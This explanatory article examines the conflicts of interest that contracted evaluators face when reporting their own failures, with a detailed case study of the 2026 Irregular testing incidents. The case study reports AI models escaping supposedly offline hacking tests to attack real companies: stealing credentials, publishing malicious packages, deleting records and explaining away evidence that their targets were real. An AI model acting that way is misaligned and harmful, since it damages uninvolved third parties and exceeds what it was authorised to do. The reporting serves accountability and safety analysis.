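# Conflicts of interest when a contracted evaluator must report failures from its own engagement

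## What contracted evaluators do and where their interests conflict

A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation hired to examine a company's accounts, computer systems or AI models and report what it finds. The client that hires it is usually the company under examination. Accounting firms have worked this way for more than a century and security testers for several decades, but AI evaluators are newer. OpenAI, one of the main developers (companies that build AI models), has supported outside tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, and California began to write AI evaluators into its laws in 2026.

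A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes others an honest judgement stands to gain or lose from that judgement. Nearly every contracted evaluator has one, because it depends on the company it examines for money, access or both. The conflict is greater when the evaluator must report a failure from its own engagement (one contracted piece of work, from agreed scope to final report), because it then holds much of the evidence and may be embarrassed by it.

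### What each kind of evaluator delivers

A financial auditor gives an opinion on accounts that the client's managers prepare. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, looks at the company's internal controls, and states whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, which means errors or fraud large enough to change a reader's decisions. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. It runs to a few pages, and investors see almost none of the work behind it.

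A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. It goes through planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and the tester delivers a list of weaknesses with advice on repairing them. Before the test starts, the tester and client agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards institute, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints on how the test will run. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) advise clients to look for the root causes of weaknesses too, which may include bad procedures as well as bad software. They also describe a trade-off in which a tester who is afraid of disrupting the system may gather too little information about its security, while one who works without safeguards may knock it offline. Their remedies include using skilled staff, logging what the testers do,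 working outside office hours and testing on duplicate systems.

The job of an AI model evaluator is less settled. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes three possible functions in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them or asking whether they measure what the developer thinks they measure. In robustness work, it applies its own methods, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In supplementation, it provides the developer with expertise, such as a biologist's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and may not check any safety claim. A reader who learns only that "outside experts tested the model" cannot tell which function they performed. The Forum also noted that few organisations could do such work and that there were no technical standards for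 it.

The arrangements around the work also differ. The table shows what is usual for a listed company's auditor, a commercial penetration tester and an AI evaluator that works with a developer.

| | Financial auditor | Penetration tester | AI model evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | The client's board, usually through an audit committee | The client's security managers | Usually the developer |
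| Who pays | The client | The client | The developer, charitable donors or both |
| Who reads the report | Investors, lenders and regulators | The client's managers and engineers, sometimes its customers | The developer, and the public where the terms allow publication |
| Who oversees the firm | A public audit regulator and professional bodies | Mostly voluntary certification bodies | No established body; California is setting up standards and a registry |

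The row on readers explains much about the incentives. A client that buys a penetration test for its own use generally wants the tester to find holes, so that it can repair them before criminals exploit them. An audit client's managers generally want a clean opinion, because outsiders will act on it. AI evaluators serve both kinds of reader, sometimes within one programme. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to work with its internal material, which developers call embedded assessment. One of them, Goodfire, studies how models work internally, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the company's own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Another, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo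 to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment for both the company and the public.

Outside such agreements, the public may have to rely on the developer's own summary. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. The testers it listed included private organisations as well as government institutes in the US and UK, which do not depend on client fees.

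AI evaluation lags furthest behind auditing in oversight. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reported that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one that creates a registry of AI evaluators. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that his office calls them the first US standards for independent third-party AI audits.

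### Missed failures, testing incidents and client misconduct

"Reporting a problem" can refer to at least three situations, and an evaluator that would be frank in one might well keep quiet in another.

- **Missed failure:** the evaluator should have found a fault and did not, as when an auditor approves accounts that conceal large debts (Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron are the standard case).
- **Testing incident:** the evaluator's own testing causes or allows harm, as when an AI model on a hacking test reaches a real company's server instead of a simulated one (the 2026 incidents at the evaluator Irregular belong under this heading).
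- **Client misconduct:** the evaluator sees the client do something wrong, as when a tester inside a developer's offices learns that managers have deleted bad results from a safety report.

A missed fault can go undetected for years because nothing happens when the evaluator overlooks it, and the best record of whether the evaluator should have noticed is often in its own files. The fault may also have been outside the agreed scope, or the client may have lied, so an evaluator that wants to protect itself can choose the most convenient explanation without saying anything plainly false. Clients differ in whether they want a missed fault investigated. Managers who hid debts from their auditor don't want the matter reopened, but a company that suffers a break-in a month after a clean penetration test will want to know what went wrong.

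A testing incident often has a victim, who may be a third party outside the contract who never agreed to the test and may not know who attacked them. An evaluator that kept proper logs can know far more about the incident than the victim does. Delaying disclosure gives the evaluator time to consult lawyers and prepare its account, but it leaves the victim less time to change passwords or warn customers. The developer also has a stake because its model did the damage. The evaluator and developer may both prefer silence, or they may blame each other, with the evaluator citing the model's behaviour and the developer citing the test environment.

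Reporting a client's misconduct does not at first call the evaluator's own competence into question, and might even improve its standing with the public. But it puts the relationship with the client at risk, because the client may end the contract, refuse further access or sue for breach of confidence. Over time, reporting the client's misconduct can also expose the evaluator's own failure to detect it. An auditor who discovers in the third year of an engagement that the client has been inventing sales all along must report the fraud and also explain why it gave clean opinions in the first two years.

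Scarfone and colleagues describe a trade-off between missed failures and testing incidents. An evaluator that faces heavy penalties for disruption and none for shallow work has a reason to test timidly, and its own failures will then tend to go unnoticed.

### The four interests

*Fees and future contracts* include payment for the current engagement and whatever the evaluator hopes to earn from the same client later, sometimes for quite different services. A fixed fee removes the direct link between findings and payment but not the hope of renewal. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, calls for embedded evaluators to refuse any reward that depends on their findings and to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations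 signed it.

*Access* means permission to use the client's systems, documents and staff. It matters especially in AI evaluation because outside testers can get an unreleased model only from its developer, which can refuse. Even an evaluator that lives on donations, and so has no fee to lose, can lose access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told CalMatters that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account of these private conversations shows that some evaluators worry about losing access, but not that anyone softened a particular finding. The terms of access in a contract can also differ from what the developer promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't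 be enough* (2026) found the November pilot much more restrictive.

*Legal liability* is exposure to lawsuits and official penalties. The client may sue over careless work, investors over accounts they relied on, and third parties over damage from a test. A tester who goes beyond the authorised targets may also break laws against computer intrusion. Admitting a failure early often looks unwise because a claimant can quote the admission in court. But silence can also be dangerous where a law or contract requires the evaluator to give notice, because concealment is then a separate wrong. An evaluator may also be sued for speaking, and the signatories of the open letter asked for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

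*Reputation* is what others believe about the evaluator's competence and honesty. It is the hardest of the four to reason about, because admitting a testing incident is evidence of honesty but also of poor control over one's tests. Audiences also differ, since the public and regulators may value an evaluator that publishes its errors, while a prospective client may prefer one known for discretion.

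An evaluator that considered only its reputation would disclose some failures and stay silent about others. As a rough calculation, disclosure is the better choice for its reputation when p × C is greater than D, where D is the reputational loss from disclosing the failure, C is the larger loss if somebody else exposes it after the evaluator has kept quiet, and p is the probability of exposure. If exposure would do four times as much reputational damage as disclosure, the evaluator does better to disclose once the chance of exposure passes 25 per cent. The chance may well be higher than that for a break-in that left traces on a victim's server, but it may be far lower for a weakness that the evaluator overlooked and no attacker has yet used. This calculation leaves out conscience, law and the harm to other people.

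Individual employees have interests that the firm's accounts do not show. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) discusses an assessment of the developer Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The assessment's checklist, taken from the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for independent evaluations, asked whether any evaluation staff worked for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. The accurate answer was "No", despite the job talks. Bak-Coleman objects that the question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and he contrasts it with the journal *PNAS*, which requires authors to consider interests from the previous 48 months. METR did disclose the job talks, and Bak-Coleman cites its disclosures page as his source.

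### The self-review threat, bias and appearance

Accountants have established terms for these pressures. IFAC's *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide to the profession's international code of ethics, lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Fees fall under self-interest, and a client's threat to sue or cut off access is intimidation. Familiarity is the sympathy that can grow from long or close contact, and advocacy arises when an accountant promotes the client's position.

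The self-review threat is the bias that arises when a firm judges its own earlier work. It can occur without payment or dishonesty. Someone who decided last spring that a control was adequate will tend to start from the same assumptions when reviewing it again, and will find the old reasons persuasive because they are their own. A missed failure almost always creates this threat, because the firm must assess whether its earlier judgement was sound. A testing incident also creates it if the people who designed the test environment decide why it failed. The threat is mostly absent when an evaluator reports a client's misconduct, unless the evaluator's own earlier reports come into question.

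A conflict of interest can also appear before anything has gone wrong. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the firm's work inside OpenAI builds on earlier joint projects, including stress tests of training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer did not intend). One question in the new pilot is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. If the assessment covers the methods from the joint project, Apollo will partly be reassessing methods on which it has already published conclusions. Its experience is also a good reason to choose it. In a field with so few qualified organisations, the evaluator that knows most about a system will often have worked on it before.

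The accountants' code separates independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means that the auditor reaches a judgement free from improper influence. Nobody outside can observe that directly, so the code also requires independence in appearance, meaning that a reasonable and informed third party would regard the auditor as independent. Under the code of ICAEW (2026), the chartered accountants' institute in England and Wales, members must identify threats, evaluate them and address those that are not at an acceptable level, without waiting for proof that a threat has distorted anything.

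Whether an evaluator is independent and whether it appears independent are separate questions. A firm with no visible ties to its client may soften a report because it privately hopes for a contract. Goodfire, by contrast, has visible ties but may still be impartial. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and in November 2026 it became an assessor of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined the approach. Outsiders have reason to ask about both relationships, though Bak-Coleman himself notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over the firm.

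Much of the criticism of AI evaluators concerns appearance in this sense. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into AI safety. Bak-Coleman (2026) shows in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that developers, charities and evaluators share donors and that people move between them. The head of one member organisation of the Forum, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are reasons for disclosure and sometimes for keeping a person off a project, but they are not evidence that a given report is wrong. A critic would need to show a problem with the report itself, such as an omitted result or a conclusion that changed after the client objected.

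A conflict of interest arises from someone's position and does not prove misconduct. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology apply this principle when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but may not vote on the recommendations concerned, even if no one has accused the member of anything.

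## The 2026 Irregular testing incidents and the order in which they were disclosed

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of real organisations while taking hacking tests that should have run offline. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests unreleased models for security risks, supplied the test environment in every case. Anthropic found the problem on July 23 while searching its own records, and told Irregular four days later. Irregular then told OpenAI. The public learned of the incidents one developer at a time, from July 30 to September 18.

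### How the models reached real systems

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". According to Irregular's mid-August post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, during which it runs thousands of simulations on the model due for release and on at least one other model for comparison.

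One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such a name does not belong to a real business or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain with the same name. The test machines also had live internet access. In most attempts, the models attacked the simulated company at the internal addresses Irregular had supplied, but in a handful they went onto the internet and attacked the real company.

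Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes two further cases, from other scenarios, in which the shared name played no reported part. The models had open internet access in all the cases. Anthropic's prompts also contributed, because they told its Claude models that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag. A model that came upon a real website therefore had instructions implying that the site was simulated.

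### July: Anthropic finds the problem and tells Irregular

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began searching its own records for similar incidents on July 23. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, because four runs had attacked the same organisation.

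Anthropic considered those four runs the most serious. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest of these incidents happened in April.

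Anthropic notified Irregular on Monday, July 27. The same day, it tried to contact the three organisations and reached two. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Irregular passed the news on quickly, at least to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on July 29, which was two days after Irregular heard from Anthropic. Anthropic went public on July 30. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson said that the company's own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". Irregular already knew by then that OpenAI's models were also involved, but left OpenAI to announce it.

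### August: OpenAI, Meta and Irregular's own account

OpenAI published its account on August 4, along with an account of a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. OpenAI wrote that a misconfigured environment in Irregular's test had let OpenAI's models onto the internet, and that one of them exploited a real website that shared the fictional target's name. Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents at other developers, so OpenAI knew in early August that the same environment had caused problems elsewhere. Irregular had not yet disclosed this to the public.

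Meta confirmed its own incident that week. According to IBM, citing a Reuters report, a testing misconfiguration gave one of Meta's models unintended internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness in an outside service.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, then asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other clients. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the company could not "go into further details" (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, August 7, 2026). The spokesperson called the known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues". Irregular would not clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents, and it did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for more incidents.

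Irregular published its own post about a week later. It wrote that it had timed the post to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. Later in the post, it made the narrower claim that the timing had allowed Irregular and "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. Google had not yet commented publicly.

An evaluator has reasonable grounds for letting clients disclose first. It usually owes each client confidentiality, and a client may need time to warn the people affected and check its facts. But Irregular could have withheld its clients' names and still said how many had incidents, or that some had not yet disclosed theirs. A reader of the opening of the mid-August post would have assumed that every affected client had already done so.

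### September: an older case and Google's confirmation

In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a batch that its July search had missed. In one transcript, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. CBS News reported the discovery around September 10 in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*.

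In its September assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic also reported that it had now notified everyone affected. The assessment includes at least one unwelcome detail missing from the July post: Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked.

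Google confirmed its incidents on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the companies, but the reported statements give no date.

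An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini incidents had the same cause as the others and that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". This is hard to reconcile with what Irregular published in August. If Google was among the developers notified in late July, Irregular knew of a fourth affected client when it declined to answer Martin's question and when it wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers. If Google heard later, the September statement was wrong. Irregular could perhaps argue that it did not consider Google "relevant" in August, but the May incidents came from the same fault.

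The table compares how long each company took from learning of an incident to giving a public account of it.

| Company | Learned of the incident | Public account | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | July 23–24 | July 30 | About a week |
| OpenAI | July 29 | August 4 | Six days |
| Meta | Late July, by Irregular's account | First week of August | Less than two weeks |
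| Irregular | July 27 | Mid-August | Nearly three weeks |
| Anthropic (January incident) | August | About September 10 | Ten days to six weeks |
| Google | Late July, by Irregular's account | September 18 | About seven weeks |

Google took the longest to disclose and did so only after a newspaper had the story. This doesn't prove that Google meant to stay silent permanently, and its reasons for waiting are not public. But three competitors had already disclosed incidents from the same supplier by early August, so Google had less reason than Anthropic to fear being the first to disclose.

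### Who detected the problem first

Anthropic wrote in July that neither it nor Irregular had known about the internet access until Anthropic detected it. Irregular's post gives a different impression. The company wrote that it had identified the interactions "as part of our review", and mentioned only later in the post that it took steps to contain the problem "after working with one of our customers".

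The available dates support Anthropic's account. Anthropic gave a date for each step, and Irregular has published no earlier one. OpenAI's notice on July 29 is also consistent with Anthropic alerting Irregular on July 27 and Irregular then checking its logs for other clients' models. Irregular may well have been the first to identify the OpenAI incidents, so its statement could be accurate for those but misleading about how the whole affair began. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told all four developers, but it was Anthropic that told Irregular about the Anthropic incidents.

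One incident dates from January, so about six months passed before anybody noticed it. Irregular said the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the suspicious activity in a hacking test constantly sets off ordinary monitoring tools. Anthropic's figures also suggest that such incidents are rare, at six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, although the two companies were not counting the same set of runs.

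The difficulty is real but can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look. It looked only because a competitor had disclosed something similar. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, that its improvements to monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests were over. Irregular ran the environment and Anthropic held the transcripts, so each had evidence of the intrusions, but neither checked it well enough to find them.

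### Where the accounts differ

Irregular wrote that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant the scenario with the shared company name, which it said had affected several clients. That scenario cannot account for the malicious software package or the scan of 9,000 targets, and both of those incidents were already public when Irregular published its post.

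The companies have also explained the internet access in different ways:

- **Anthropic** called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and also referred to a misconfiguration.
- **OpenAI** described tests "intended to be isolated from the internet" and a misconfiguration in the testing environment.
- **Irregular** wrote in August that access was "unintentionally made available", while arguing that some realistic tests need controlled access.

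A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically had internet access. In August, Irregular executives told Calcalist that testers want a model "connected to the real world" because a real attacker would be. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that by September Irregular had accepted some of the responsibility for an incorrect setting on its side but also pointed to a particular setup in its customers' software.

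Responsibility depends on which of these versions is right. If Irregular and the client had agreed that a test would run offline and Irregular left the connection open, Irregular made the error. If they had never agreed on this, the client was also at fault, particularly where it wrote a prompt telling the model it had no connection. The answer might differ between clients, since Irregular used different settings for different experiments.

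Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler account at a Bloomberg conference in London on November 3. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day. This comes closer than the September explanation to accepting that the error was Irregular's. "The same day" presumably means the day Irregular learned of the fault, because the January incident shows that the exposure had lasted for months.

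### Irregular's clients and funding

All four developers were Irregular's customers, and they compete with one another. When Irregular investigated the fault, it was examining its own work for several clients at once, and anything it said publicly about one could draw attention to the others. It also had information that no single client could have had. For example, it reported that different models had attacked the same real domain, so one organisation may have suffered intrusions by models from more than one developer.

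Irregular had built its business around these customers before the incidents. A March 2026 Ynetnews profile, *Meet the gatekeepers of AI, the Israeli company seeking to shield us*, described rising revenues and named the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as clients. In 2025 Irregular had announced $80 million in funding in a round led by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia's *Securing the AI Frontier* promoted the company's work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Irregular's share of revenue from each client is not public, but a company that depends on a handful of large developers would find any one of them hard to replace.

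Irregular does not seem to have lost OpenAI or Anthropic as customers because of the disclosures. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that both companies said in August they were still working with Irregular. It also cites CNBC's assessment that few organisations could run advanced hacking tests on AI models. The others CNBC named were METR and Apollo Research. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its external cybersecurity evaluations under new conditions, including a check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.

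Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company had lost no clients, that its relationships with them had grown stronger, and that the episode had brought it more visibility and job applicants. It now had 50 employees. Nevo has an obvious interest in making these claims, and he gave the interview before Google's incidents became public.

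The funding report of September 23 gives his claim some support. Globes reported, without naming a source, that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion in a round led by the investment firms Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. Irregular did not respond to questions about the round, and Globes noted that it was not final and that its size could change. The reported valuation shows that investors were prepared to consider the company after four clients had disclosed incidents, but not that the incidents helped, since demand for AI security testing was growing anyway. The date the talks began is not public, so there is no basis for linking them to Irregular's silence in August.

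### How clients benefit when a vendor takes the blame

A developer whose model has attacked a real company would usually prefer the cause to be a faulty test environment, which is embarrassing but can be fixed in a day. A model that attacks despite signs that its targets are real raises doubts about the developer's training methods and products. Constantin wrote in September that four developers losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, while one badly configured environment is a story about managing suppliers.

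Several of the developers' statements supported the supplier explanation. OpenAI stressed that the incident involved no sophisticated escape and that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Google said in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) that it did not regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, meaning that the model had not acted against its developer's intentions in any deeper sense. Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

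Anthropic later withdrew much of that judgement. On August 31 it described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: a tendency to explain away evidence and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In an experiment reported in its September assessment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each response that the model had received from the systems it was using during the Mythos 5 incident, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79 per cent of the responses as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

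In another test, researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour did not change much. It stopped attacking the real target only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live and on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that in July it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs, partly because it was hurrying to disclose. It still thought the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

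On Anthropic's evidence, the supplier's fault was necessary for these incidents but was only part of the cause. The experiments concern Claude, and the other developers' models may have behaved differently. OpenAI, Meta and Google may or may not reach similar conclusions if they investigate in the same depth. Until they publish comparable work, their explanations deserve the same caution as Irregular's, because they too have a stake in the incidents they describe.

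The developers had reasons not to press the point too hard. They needed Irregular for further testing, and an open quarrel could have raised questions about their own prompts and monitoring. In its July post, Anthropic thanked Irregular and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

### What is not public

Irregular's contracts with the four developers are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular had to report an incident within a fixed time, whether it needed a client's permission to speak, or who would pay for damage to an outside organisation. The exact dates when Irregular notified Meta and Google are also missing, as is the total number of organisations affected. The developers' figures can't be added up to get that total, because models from more than one developer may have attacked the same organisation.

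Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer Martin's questions about whether any affected organisation was considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them. Google's confirmation in September partly answered his question about further clients, but Irregular's statements do not make clear whether there were any more.

The missing contracts matter most for judging Irregular's conduct in August, because they would show whether a confidentiality clause prevented it from saying that a fourth client was affected or whether it chose to wait. If a clause did prevent it, the clients who had agreed to that clause share responsibility for the silence.

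## How payment and reputation affect what an evaluator reports

A company hiring an evaluator can estimate when the evaluator would gain by not reporting its own failure, though it can't know in advance whether the evaluator would report one. The estimate needs only three quantities, all of which the company can influence.

### When silence pays

The rough calculation about reputation extends to everything an evaluator might lose. Let D now be the whole cost of promptly disclosing a testing incident, including compensation and lost business. Let S be the penalty that concealment adds if others find out, such as a fine or the departure of clients who would have forgiven the accident. With p again as the chance of exposure, silence costs p(D + S) on average, so it pays when

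p < D / (D + S).

These numbers are invented. If D and S are both 10, an evaluator expects to lose less by staying silent than by disclosing when the chance of exposure is below 10/20, or 50 per cent. If S is 40, the threshold falls to 10/50, or 20 per cent. An evaluator that puts the chance of exposure at 30 per cent loses 10 by disclosing. With S at 10, it loses 6 on average by staying silent, so it stays silent. With S at 40, it loses 15 on average by staying silent, so it does better to disclose.

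Punishing the failure itself more harshly has the opposite effect. If D rises from 10 to 40 while S stays at 10, the threshold goes up to 80 per cent. A client that threatens to end the contract after any accident therefore gives its evaluator a reason to hide accidents.

The client also affects p, because it is often the only other party with evidence. Suppose the victim or a journalist has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the failure unaided, and a client willing to talk has a 40 per cent chance of revealing it. The combined chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.6), or 46 per cent. With D at 10 and S at 40, the evaluator is better off disclosing. If the client wants the failure kept secret, p drops to 10 per cent and the evaluator is better off staying silent.

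A client that prefers silence can also make disclosure more expensive. Suppose it would take away a contract worth 15 from an evaluator that disclosed its own failure, but not from one whose failure was exposed by a journalist. Disclosure would now cost 25. Even with a 46 per cent chance of exposure, silence would be cheaper, with an expected cost of 23.

Sometimes one fault affects several clients, and each holds logs that show it. If each of four clients has an independent 15 per cent chance of revealing the fault, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 per cent. With S at 40, an evaluator gains by staying silent if it has one such client, but not if it has four. But clients may not act independently. They may all keep quiet because they fear the same lawsuit, in which case the extra logs hardly raise p. One disclosure can also set off others, as OpenAI's did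 in July 2026.

Before signing a contract, a client can raise p by arranging to keep its own copy of the test logs, and lower D by promising not to end the contract over a promptly reported accident.

The formula applies only when someone at the evaluator recognises a failure and weighs the options, which often doesn't happen. An engineer who sees a test machine contact an unfamiliar address may record it as harmless background traffic, so no manager has to decide whether to disclose it. A firm can also report every event it calls an incident and still conceal many failures by defining "incident" narrowly.

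The choice is also rarely just whether to disclose. An evaluator may disclose late, or admit the fault but not its extent. D and S count only the evaluator's own losses, so if the evaluator loses 10 from a failure, the victim could lose 1,000 without affecting the evaluator's choice.

### Bias that people do not notice

Someone who wants to be fair may still favour a client. Three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can put a client's interests aside when they have good reason to.

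The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms in the US, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems that US rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half the auditors that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in it. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4 per cent of the time. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

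The effect of eight percentage points is modest, but it came from just a line in a questionnaire. The auditors had no real client and were not accountable to anyone. They also had reasons to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse. A real client might have a much stronger influence, although a real audit also has reviewers who might catch a lenient judgement.

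The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They read about a fictional company and negotiated its sale. Every agent gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the experimenter would see. For the private figure, the researchers asked the agents to be as impartial as they could and gave them a financial reason to do so by paying them $3 extra if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors.

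The agents could not value the company impartially, even in private. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat $9, some a share of their side's success, and some a small fee plus whatever future business their principal chose to award. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their side, were biased.

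The prospect of future business changed what agents told their principals. Only 17 per cent of agents with that prospect endorsed the principal's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the other agents. But two-thirds of the revisions suggested by agents with that prospect were more extreme in the principal's favour, so their lower endorsement rate is not evidence of independence.

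In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their principals, whom some never met. Sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million), and getting to know the principal did not significantly widen the gap. The agents also overestimated their own accuracy. More than half bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only a quarter were. In both experiments, they admitted to some bias but greatly underestimated its size.

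Moore and colleagues conclude that heavier legal penalties do little about this kind of bias, because penalties affect only choices that people know they are making. In the formula, raising S will not help if the evaluator sincerely believes there is nothing to disclose. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction", meaning that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them.

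The later experiments could easily have missed a real effect of pay, because each had only 56 agents split between three conditions. A flat fee may well be better than a bonus for good news, but the experiments give no reason to think that a flat fee makes an evaluator impartial.

### Firms with many clients and firms with a few

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave an economic reason to expect more honesty from large audit firms. An auditor that already knows a client's books can earn more from another year's work than the work costs, so the client can pressure it by threatening to leave. But the firm also earns such profits from its other clients, who may leave if they learn that it hid a problem to please one of them. Because a large firm has more clients, it has more of these profits to lose by hiding a problem for any one of them.

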